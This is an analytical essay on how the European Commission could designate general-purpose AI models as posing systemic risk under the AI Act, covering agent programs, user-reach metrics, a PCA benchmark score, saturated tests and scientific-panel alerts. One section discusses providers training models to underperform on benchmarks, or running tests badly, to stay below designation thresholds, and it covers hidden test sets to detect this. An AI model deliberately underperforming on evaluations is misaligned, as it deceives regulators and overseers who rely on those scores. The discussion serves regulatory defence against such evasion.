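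The agent program can greatly change a model's test score. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model has to work out for itself how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard program and 99.9% with another program on the same day. The second program used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with.

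This raises the question of whether the Commission should judge the model or the system built around it. Designation applies to a model, and the Act distinguishes models from systems. Röttger and colleagues illustrate the difference with ChatGPT, a system, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06, one of the models it has used. A provider could argue that it should not have extra duties just because another company, perhaps without its knowledge, has written a clever agent program for its model.

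It would be better to assess the model together with the software its users can realistically obtain than to test it with no tools. The annex expressly requires the Commission to consider the tools, and leaving them out would give a poor estimate of the risk, since people who want a model to do difficult work will connect it to tools if they can. For a closed model, the software to include depends partly on which tools the provider allows. For a model with public weights, it should include any good agent program that is freely available.

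A fair comparison also requires testing the frontier models under similar conditions. If the Commission tested a small model in an elaborate agent program and a frontier model in a basic one, it could find them equivalent only because the programs differed. It could avoid this by using the same program for both, though a program may suit one model better than another. Testing each model in the program that suits it best would be fairer but more expensive. Either way, the Commission should state in its decision which program or programs it used.

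A model's autonomy under criterion (e) can rise long after its release, without any change to the model, as agent programs improve. The Commission can still designate the model at that point.

### Business users and end-users

Under criterion (f), the Commission considers whether a model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach. The annex presumes such an impact once the provider or others have made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This is the only numerical threshold in the annex, and most of the terms that define it need interpretation.

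A model can be "made available to" many businesses that never use it. A cloud platform may offer dozens of models to all its customers, most of whom will never try more than a few. Read literally, the criterion would count every registered business customer for every model on the platform, so an obscure model could pass 10,000 on the day the platform added it. A narrower reading would count only businesses that have signed up for the particular model, but many platforms do not ask for a separate registration.

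The number of businesses is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. A company whose app serves 20 million Europeans counts as one business user, as does a self-employed translator with an unused account. If the company has its seat in the United States, it does not count towards the 10,000, because it is not established in the Union.

Criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, corrects for some of this. It has no threshold, and its wording is not limited to users in the Union, although the number of EU users would be more relevant to a model's impact on the EU market. Registered accounts are still a poor measure of use, because some people have several accounts, many accounts are dormant, and some chatbots don't require an account. People who use a model through another company's app register with that company, so the model's provider may not know how many there are. A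 chatbot account may also give access to several models, without the user knowing which one is answering.

### How to measure reach

Röttger and colleagues propose defining a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot and a developer who uses the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. It excludes people who read an article written by a model or whose e-mail a model filters for spam. If such indirect contact counted, the major models would all reach every internet user, and the measure would be useless.

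This definition fits the harm that concerns them, the cumulative effect of slight biases in a model's answers. Their examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one whose preference for American norms gradually makes European culture more uniform. These biases all have their effect through people who talk to the model, so it makes sense to count those people.

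The measure is less suitable for other harms. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave aside models in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance, where what a model does matters more than how many people use it. A model used by a few hundred bank employees could be important to the internal market but have almost no reach as they define it.

They propose three figures for each model, which the companies that offer access to it would report every month:

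- the number of registered users who sent more than N requests to the model through a chatbot or other user interface;
- for interfaces that work without registration, the number of unique IP addresses (the numerical addresses of internet connections) that sent more than N requests;
- the number of API users who made more than N requests to the model.

N should be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. IP addresses are a noisier measure than accounts, since one person may use several addresses. For APIs, Röttger and colleagues prefer to count users rather than keys (the codes that identify an account to the API) or requests, because one user may have many keys and make a very large number of requests.

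The number of API users is still a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one API user may be a researcher and another a company whose app has a million customers. Röttger and colleagues would therefore ask the company behind the app to report its users as well, and the authority would add up all the reports for a model. Some people would be counted twice, for example because they use the same model in two apps. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible, but they have no data to support this, and it might not be negligible for a model that many popular apps share.

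The proposal has two thresholds. The first determines which companies have to report, based on the number of users across all the general-purpose models a company offers. Röttger and colleagues think this threshold could plausibly be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. The second determines when a model's reach becomes relevant to its systemic risk, and they suggest millions of users. They do not give exact numbers because there is little public information on how many people use each model, particularly in the EU. Companies could start reporting several months before the authority fixed the thresholds. The authority could then set the reporting threshold to cover, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest companies.

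Röttger and colleagues see no good alternative to usage reports from companies. Downloads, social media mentions and internet searches measure popularity, but do not show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. Surveys would be expensive to repeat often enough, and most people do not know which model they are using. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. It probably cannot demand them from many of the companies involved, because a company that only hosts someone else's model is not that model's provider under the Act.

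The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, has a working system for counting users. *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's self-reported figure was higher, according to *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (Business Standard, 2026). But that figure counts users of a service, so it cannot simply be used for any of the models behind ChatGPT.

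| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII, criterion (f) | Registered business users established in the Union | 10,000 | The Act presumes a high impact on the internal market |
| Annex XIII, criterion (g) | Registered end-users | None | The Commission considers the number |
| Proposal by Röttger and colleagues | People who use a model directly in a month | Probably millions | Reach becomes a relevant factor |
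| Digital Services Act | Average monthly users of a service in the EU | More than 45 million | The service can enter the stricter class |

The DSA also weakens the case for using reach to designate the models behind the very largest chatbots. It requires OpenAI to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks, including those to fundamental rights and elections, which covers much of the harm from political and social bias. The Article 55 duties fit that harm less obviously. Röttger and colleagues found that all four main systemic risks in the third draft of the code of practice came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes were secondary considerations. But they found most of the draft's commitments general enough to apply to risks from reach. Designation would add most for a widely used model whose services are too small for the stricter DSA rules or fall outside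 them.

### Models whose users nobody registers

Both user criteria work badly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a provider publishes the files without asking for registration, it has no registered business users, however many companies run the model. Those companies can install it on their own computers, build it into products and give it a new name, so the provider may not know how many there are.

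As a substitute for user counts, download figures can be too high or too low. One company's automated software may download the same model thousands of times, while another company may download it once and serve millions of customers with it. Röttger and colleagues also object that the figures are not limited to the EU and do not show when people stop using a model.

Their own proposal would solve part of the problem by requiring reports from the companies that host a model, regardless of who developed it. It also covers private installations, such as a chatbot for a company's employees, if the company has enough users to pass the reporting threshold. It leaves out individuals who run a model on their own computers, on the grounds that their numbers would hardly matter against a threshold in the millions. This is reasonable for harms from bias. It would be a serious omission for the misuse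 of dangerous capabilities, since a single private user may be enough to cause harm, but reach is the wrong criterion for that risk anyway.

Until hosts have to report, the Commission could ask the largest ones to share figures voluntarily. These would give a minimum number of users, which may be enough to show that a model has a high impact. The Commission could also argue that when a platform offers an open-weight model, its registered business customers count towards the 10,000, since the annex does not require them to be registered with the provider. This is a fair reading of the text, but as described above, most of those customers may never have used the model.

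### How much the 10,000-user presumption decides

Under the compromise text of November 2023, a model could be classified as posing systemic risk based on its number of business users alone. The Council of the EU listed significant impact through reach as a condition separate from high-impact capabilities, and presumed that a model met it at 10,000 registered business users. The provider would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, as it would for a model that met the compute threshold, then proposed at 10^26 FLOP.

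The legislators removed that condition from the final Act and moved the number, unchanged, into Annex XIII. This may also explain why Article 51(1)(b) refers to an impact "equivalent to those set out in point (a)" when point (a) sets out no impact. In the draft, the corresponding words referred to points (a) and (b), and point (b) was the condition on reach. The legislators seem to have deleted the condition but kept the word "impact".

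The change greatly narrowed the presumption's effect. Reaching 10,000 business users now establishes only that a model has a high impact on the internal market under criterion (f). The Commission must still consider the other six criteria and find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent overall. The provider does not have to notify anyone when it reaches the number, and the presumption has no effect unless the Commission opens a case. The annex does not say how a provider could rebut the presumption, but it could presumably try to, for example by showing that most of its registered customers never used the model.

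It would be worrying if the presumption decided more than this, because 10,000 businesses is a low threshold for a market the size of the EU. A modest model that is cheap and convenient could easily exceed it, and many models on large cloud platforms may already do so if every registered business customer counts. In that case, the Commission would learn very little from a model passing the threshold, and should give more weight to how many businesses and people actually use it.

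The Commission can find that a model with fewer than 10,000 registered business users has a high impact, but it then has to prove this with other evidence. For an open-weight model with no registered users, such evidence will usually be the only way to satisfy criterion (f).

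## Measuring capability with benchmarks

To designate a model for its capabilities, the Commission has to compare it with the most advanced models, but neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII explains how. The most detailed method is in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six external studies published by the JRC. The paper suggests combining a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score and comparing it with a reference model's score.

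The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues is external advice, not Commission policy, and the editors at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) describe it as the authors' opinion. The JRC ran the project in close collaboration with the AI Office and expects the studies to inform how the Commission applies the AI Act. But Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is a suitable technical tool for classifying models under Article 51. If the Commission used a score from this method in a decision, the Commission itself would have to defend the method.

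### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues look for widely accepted benchmarks on which the best models can still improve. Each benchmark should measure general abilities or add something the other tests miss. The questions should be public so that providers can test their own models. As a rule of thumb, running a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

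They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a set of over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 academic subjects;
- GPQA-diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels in a collection of competition mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks;
- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model works as an agent to fix faults in real software (they would use 50 of its 500 tasks);
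- MLE-Bench, in which an agent does machine-learning engineering, in a reduced "lite" version.

Their worked example uses only the four tests from MMLU-Pro to HumanEval, so it does not measure how well a model works autonomously.

### From four scores to one

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 80% may be ordinary on an easy benchmark and outstanding on a hard one. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average score and dividing by a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. On every benchmark, a result of 1 then means that the model scored one typical deviation above the average.

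They then use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. With only two tests, each model would be a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming too, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the line along which the cloud is longest. A model's position on this line is its score on the first principal component, which contains most of the information in the two original scores. With four tests the cloud has four dimensions, but PCA works the same way. Further components describe the spread that remains in other directions.

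Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability. For each model, they calculate

score = Σ vᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's result on test i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and the spread of all models' results on that test, and vᵢ is the weight that PCA gives it. Because the averages, spreads and weights stay fixed once the table is complete, the calculation simplifies to

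score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

where x₁ to x₄ are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. An average model in the table scores 0, and a model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

The four tests count almost equally in this formula, even though their multipliers differ. Before the conversion back to ordinary scores, each test contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight, so the score is close to a simple average of the four standardised results. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were closest together, which makes each percentage point count for more. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version with nearly equal weights, which they think would lose very little accuracy and be easier for the public to understand.

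### Working through two models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with data from early 2025. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, so its score is the threshold. Its results give

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The table in the study has 0.993, because it uses unrounded weights, and the threshold is therefore 0.99. (With the rounded weights, GPT-4o would narrowly miss its own threshold, so a regulator should publish the exact figures.) For DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the calculation is

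2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

or 1.827 with unrounded weights. DeepSeek-V3 is well above the threshold, mainly because it did much better than GPT-4o in science and mathematics.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.792 |
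| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

These scores only illustrate the method. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their trial a proof of concept with many known failures, and they used estimates for a few missing results. All the models in the table are now far behind the frontier.

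### Where to set the threshold

Eight of the 33 models scored higher than GPT-4o, so nine, including GPT-4o itself, would have met the threshold. With o1-preview as the reference, only o1-preview and o3-mini would have met it. The choice of reference model therefore matters more than any statistical detail, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the regulator as a legal and policy decision. They call their own choice arbitrary and consider OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic for July 2025.

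One recommendation is to set the threshold between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable model outside that group. The Commission would first have to decide which models belong to the group. Principal component analysis can rank models, but it cannot determine how far below the best model the group extends. The Commission would still have to interpret "most advanced" in Article 3(64), and a provider could challenge that interpretation even if it accepted every score.

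The method is also imprecise close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.05 less than GPT-4o, a gap it would have closed by answering four more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly. Chance can easily produce such a difference. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, tested one open-weight model on GPQA-diamond with various prompts and settings, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and results varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. A difference of six percentage points on this test changes the formula's score by almost 0.2.

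Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs for every question-and-answer test except MMLU-Pro, which reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The Commission would do better to calculate a margin of error and treat models within it as undecided. For those models it could rely more on the other Annex XIII criteria.

### Screening out weaker models

Running every test on every model would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a screen with three steps. The percentages are illustrative.

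1. The model takes MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, the assessment ends and the regulator does not assume high-impact capabilities.
2. The model takes GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. It needs 40% and 45% respectively to continue.
3. The model takes the remaining tests, including the expensive agent tests, and the regulator calculates the overall score.

In the trial data, the MMLU-Pro step would have removed 19 of the 33 models. The science and mathematics tests would have removed three of the remaining 14, if a model has to pass both. The wording could also mean that a model is removed only if it fails both. All nine models at or above the threshold would have reached the last step, so for these data the screen saves a good deal of work without missing any model that the formula would identify.

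### Whether the score measures general capability

The first component explained 69% of the variation in the trial, the second 18% and the third 6%. One number can therefore describe most of the differences between the models, but it leaves out nearly a third of them.

The technique comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. In their sample of 77 models, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together explained about 97%. They also found that the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute within a family of similar models, but that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Two models with the same score may therefore have needed very different amounts of compute, which supports using benchmarks in a designation.

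Other studies have found a similar pattern in different data. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model that ranks high in one subject is therefore likely to rank high in others.

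This common factor may not be a real ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the component PCA extracts is largely a proxy for model size, because large models do better at everything. Kearns also objects that PCA does not account for measurement error, which ties the result too closely to the particular tests used. An alternative statistical model that separates size from capability predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

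The score is calculated only from test results, so a small model that answers as many questions correctly as a large one gets the same score. It can therefore help identify small but capable models, which a measure of size could not do. The criticism undermines the name "general capability" more than the comparison between models. The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by claiming only that a model matches the reference model on a broad set of tests.

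A more serious difficulty is that the common factor may be weaker among the models the law is about. The 33 models in the trial range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and almost any test would show a large gap between those two. The Commission needs to distinguish between models near the frontier, which differ in subtler ways. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that, across four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The later group had just four models, too few to confirm a trend. Still, it would make sense for models to differ more in their strengths as developers specialise.

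Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides some further evidence of this. In a principal component analysis of newer benchmarks, the first component explained about half the variation. A smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values on it. The post describes two possible explanations for the first component. One underlying ability could improve performance on everything, or developers could be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark results look much the same in either case. But if the abilities are separate, a developer with a small budget could match the best models in one area and ignore the rest, and the combined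 score would not show this.

### How robust the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the data would alter the ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97, which means that about 9 of the 528 possible pairs in a ranking of 33 models changed places. With errors twice as large, tau fell to 0.91, or about 23 pairs. Leaving out any one of the four benchmarks gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing 20 of the 33 models at random had even less effect, with tau averaging 0.98.

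They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they describe the analysis as preliminary. The results show that the overall ranking does not depend on one test or a few models. They are less reassuring for a provider close to the threshold, because a change of a single place can decide whether its model qualifies, and such a change barely affects tau. The random errors also resemble ordinary noise, so they do not represent a test that fails completely for one model, as one did in the trial.

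### How DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In the trial it scored −2.658 and came 31st out of 33, below the much older Llama 2 7B. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The test counted unfinished answers as wrong.

Later results show that the score was misleading. The testing company Vals AI lists DeepSeek-R1 at 83.2% on its *MMLU Pro* page, compared with 49.9% in the trial. Vals AI used a different prompt, with worked examples, but its figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are within three points of the trial's, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the gap. Krakauer used PCA on a similar set of benchmarks and put DeepSeek-R1 level with o1-preview at the top.

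Under the tiered screen, the assessment of DeepSeek-R1 would have ended with MMLU-Pro, and nobody would have calculated its overall score. The screen would have cleared one of the best models available because of a technical fault. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their table may contain other such cases. One candidate is QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, which scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other tests.

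Such failures are common with open-weight models, which evaluators often have to run through other companies' servers. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut off answers early or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, and others returned errors. These problems affected newer models more. The instructions Hobbhahn and colleagues drafted for running the tests specify the type of prompt, the number of runs and the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), but not a minimum length for the model's answers. A regulator should add one, and should repeat any test whose result is far below published figures.

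The choice of software matters even more for agent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that a different agent program could change the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic reports that an agent with generous computing resources can solve problems it otherwise could not. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model the same basic tools for running commands, executing Python and editing code, and would not aim for the best possible performance because they only need to compare models. That is reasonable for a ranking, but it could understate what a model can do with better tools, which criterion (e) requires the Commission to consider.

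Errors of this kind nearly always lower a score, because a broken test rarely makes a weak model answer hard questions correctly. A high score is therefore much better evidence for designation than a low score is against it, provided that the questions were not in the model's training data.

### Providers that want a low score

Most companies want their models to do well on benchmarks, but a provider has a reason to want a low score if a high one would subject it to the duties of Article 55. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss two ways to lower a score on purpose. A provider could train the model to do worse, either on all the tests or only on the one where a worse result would lower its overall score most. It could also run the tests badly, for instance with a poor agent program.

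Their main reply is that a low score damages a provider's reputation, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. They would also forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the result, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. Detailed instructions would leave little room to run the question-and-answer tests badly. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods a provider claimed to have used, the regulator's results would prevail.

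Concern for reputation is probably enough to stop a provider from making a leading model look mediocre. It deters providers less near the threshold, where a slightly lower score is enough to fall below it. In the trial, Qwen2.5-72B would have dropped below GPT-4o by losing about four percentage points on GPQA-diamond, and few customers would have noticed.

The tiered screen makes evasion easier, because a bad result on one test ends the assessment. DeepSeek-V3 would have had to lose a little over 11 points on MMLU-Pro to fall below 65%. Under the full formula, the same loss would have lowered its score by only about 0.3, leaving it well above the threshold. The regulator could reduce this weakness by checking a random sample of the models that fail early, which would cost little because the early tests are cheap.

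A benchmark score can also exaggerate a model's abilities if the model was trained on the test questions and memorised the answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the questions to be public so that providers can test their own models, but public questions are more likely to end up in training data. They therefore suggest that the regulator keep hidden test sets as well. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably memorised some of them, while one that does much better on the hidden questions may be underperforming deliberately.

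The Commission's most convincing safeguard is to run its own tests. It can run the question-and-answer tests without the provider's help if the model is open-weight or sold through an API. Providers' results are still useful for a first selection, and Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA-diamond scores matched independent runs. But those developers were probably trying to score high, so the finding is weak evidence of how providers would behave if a high score brought extra duties.

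### Tests that have worn out by 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years now become saturated within months. Most of the benchmarks in the proposed basket are saturated.

Vals AI has stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models because it is saturated. By September 2026 the best result was 92.4%, and 130 of the 138 entries on its list, including GPT-4o in 115th place, exceeded the 65% that the proposed screen requires. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page marks the test as archived. Epoch AI considers GPQA "clearly saturated", along with many classic tests in science, mathematics and coding. In the trial, o3-mini had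 already scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval, two tests of that kind. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval was saturated by May 2025.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

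On a saturated benchmark, weaker models can too easily match the scores of frontier models. If twenty models score between 88% and 92%, one that scores 89% seems equal to the best, even if harder questions would show a wide gap. A provider could fairly object to a designation based on such a result.

Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw this and recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions every six months. But their definition would recognise saturation too late, because they count a benchmark as saturated only when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. By that rule neither MMLU-Pro nor GPQA-diamond is saturated, although the best models have nearly stopped improving on both, possibly because the answer key is wrong for some of the remaining questions. They suggest lowering the maximum to allow for faulty questions, but the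 regulator would first have to find out how many there are.

Six-monthly updates would also be difficult if the benchmarks were part of a delegated act. The period for objections alone can last six months, so a new basket could be out of date when it took effect. This is less of a problem for designation, because the Commission can use any suitable evaluation as evidence in an individual decision and can choose the best tests available at the time.

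Replacements will probably cost more. Epoch AI suggests tests with images, longer tasks or answers that are harder to grade, and notes that these take more time and money to create. Many would exceed the limit of $1,000 and three days that Hobbhahn and colleagues had in mind. That limit makes sense when hundreds of providers test their own models, but it is stricter than necessary for a regulator investigating a single model.

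Another option is to combine many more tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates which of two tests is harder from the results of models evaluated on both, which lets it put models on a common scale even if they were evaluated on different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. With this approach, a regulator could add new tests without discarding old results, whereas the formula in the JRC study needs a result for every test. The index would still measure only general capability.

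### General capability and dangerous capability

A model can be mediocre overall but very good at something dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the JRC's external studies, argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier may still help people carry out cyberattacks or even a nuclear attack. General tests rarely measure dangerous abilities like these; a mathematics score, for example, does not show whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious.

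Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" approach, in which the regulator considers both general capability and the results of safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks test for particular harms, such as producing dangerous instructions or deceiving people. To limit the cost, testing would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would take the inexpensive capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold, or are intended for sensitive areas such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would then take more thorough safety tests.

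This arrangement would miss some of the models Vanschoren is worried about. A model with modest general scores but unusual skill in biology or hacking would normally leave the process after the inexpensive tests, unless its provider intended it for a sensitive area. Those tests cover manipulation and loss of control, but not weapons or cyberattacks. The first tier would be better if it included a short test, even a crude one, for each of the main systemic risks.

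Vanschoren also largely equates a model's tendency to cause harm with its ability to do so. A model may refuse to help with a biological weapon but still be able to explain exactly how to make one. Many safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses, which depends on safeguards that users can often remove if the model is open-weight. Since safeguards do not exempt a model from designation, the Commission should mainly test what the model can do when it does not refuse.

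Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 datasets but notes that many cover very narrow questions and some contain questions written by models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly well developed, and several groups are working on tests for biological and chemical weapons, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. There are few common standards, so results from different developers are hard to compare. Vanschoren therefore also recommends red-teaming, in which experts search for ways to make a model cause harm.

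Despite these weaknesses, safety tests could provide evidence of specific risks, which the combined score cannot. A high score in science and mathematics only suggests that a model might present systemic risks. If the same model also helped testers with a realistic cyberattack about as well as the most advanced models do, the Commission would know what the risk is and how it compares with the risk from those models. For a model that matches the most advanced ones only in hacking, such a test may be the only good evidence, since its average score would be unremarkable. The Commission would then have to justify treating a match in one dangerous area as enough for designation.

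## Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider does not have to report a small model with one dangerous ability, so the Commission could easily overlook it. The scientific panel can bring the model to the AI Office's attention with a reasoned warning called a qualified alert. The AI Office must then decide whether to investigate. The alert does not itself change the model's classification under the Act, but designation may follow.

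### The two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" either of the following:

- (a) a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- (b) a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions of Article 51, the article on classification.

Suspicion is a low standard, which is sensible because an alert comes before any investigation. The panel does not have to assess the model against the Annex XIII criteria or prove that it is equivalent to the most advanced ones. But ground (a) requires the panel to describe a particular risk from a particular model, so a general worry about AI is not enough.

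If biologists found that an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP gives usable advice on making a pathogen more infectious, that would support an alert under ground (a), even if the model's general benchmark scores were mediocre. Ground (b) would fit better if the model matched the most advanced models on a broad set of tests but nobody had yet found a specific danger.

The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the provider. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative. A contact is easy to find at a large company but may take some work to find for an open-weight model from outside the EU, because the provider does not have to appoint a representative in the Union unless the model presents systemic risk.

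### Which alerts can lead to designation

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel under Article 90(1), point (a). The reference to point (a) is puzzling because point (b) concerns classification. Read literally, Article 52(4) would let the panel prompt a designation by warning of a concrete risk, but not by warning that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

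One explanation consistent with the text is that ground (b) covers only models that are already in the class by law, such as one trained above the compute threshold by a provider that never notified the Commission. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models meets Article 51 automatically, but a model that is only "equivalent" meets it once the Commission has decided so, and strictly speaking the panel cannot claim before then that it does. The Commission would deal with models under ground (b) using the last sentence of Article 52(1), and only ground (a) would be left for models that still need a decision under Article 52(4).

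The preamble makes it doubtful that the legislators intended anything so intricate. In Recital 163, the second ground covers a model that meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification, which fits a model still awaiting a decision. Recital 113 describes alerts as a way for the AI Office to learn of models that may belong in the class. Article 51(1)(b) also mentions designation after a qualified alert without limiting the ground. A drafting mistake in Article 52(4) is therefore the more likely explanation.

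The mistake, if it is one, hardly limits the Commission. It can always designate a model on its own initiative, and nothing in the Act prevents it from using what it learned from an alert under ground (b). A provider would gain little by contesting the reference to the wrong ground, since the Commission must justify the designation with the Annex XIII criteria either way. The panel can also avoid the question by citing both grounds when the evidence supports both. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the panel's powers, does not make the distinction and treats either kind of alert as a possible route to designation.

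Article 90(3) is similarly odd. It requires an alert to include the contact details of the provider of the model "with systemic risk", which most likely means a model that the panel suspects of belonging to the class. The phrase cannot be limited to models already in the class, because Article 52(4) provides for designating models after an alert. Both grounds for alerts in Article 90(1) also refer simply to "a general-purpose AI model".

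### How the panel adopts an alert

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's rules. With 60 members, they work as follows:

| Step | Who acts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an alert | Members of the panel | None; they may start at any time |
| Holding a hearing to gather evidence | The chair, through the secretariat | At least three members ask for it |
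| Requesting information from a provider | The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task | At least 20 members authorise it and the AI Office agrees |
| Adopting the alert | The whole panel | At least 31 members support it |
| Deciding whether to investigate | The AI Office | Within two weeks of receiving the complete alert |

Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so the panel can examine a model even if the Commission never asks it to. The regulation does not require a minimum number of members to begin the work.

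Hearings are open to outside stakeholders, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. A hearing about a single model would therefore warn its provider and the public that an alert might be coming. Hearings are better suited to general questions, such as how to test small models for hacking skills.

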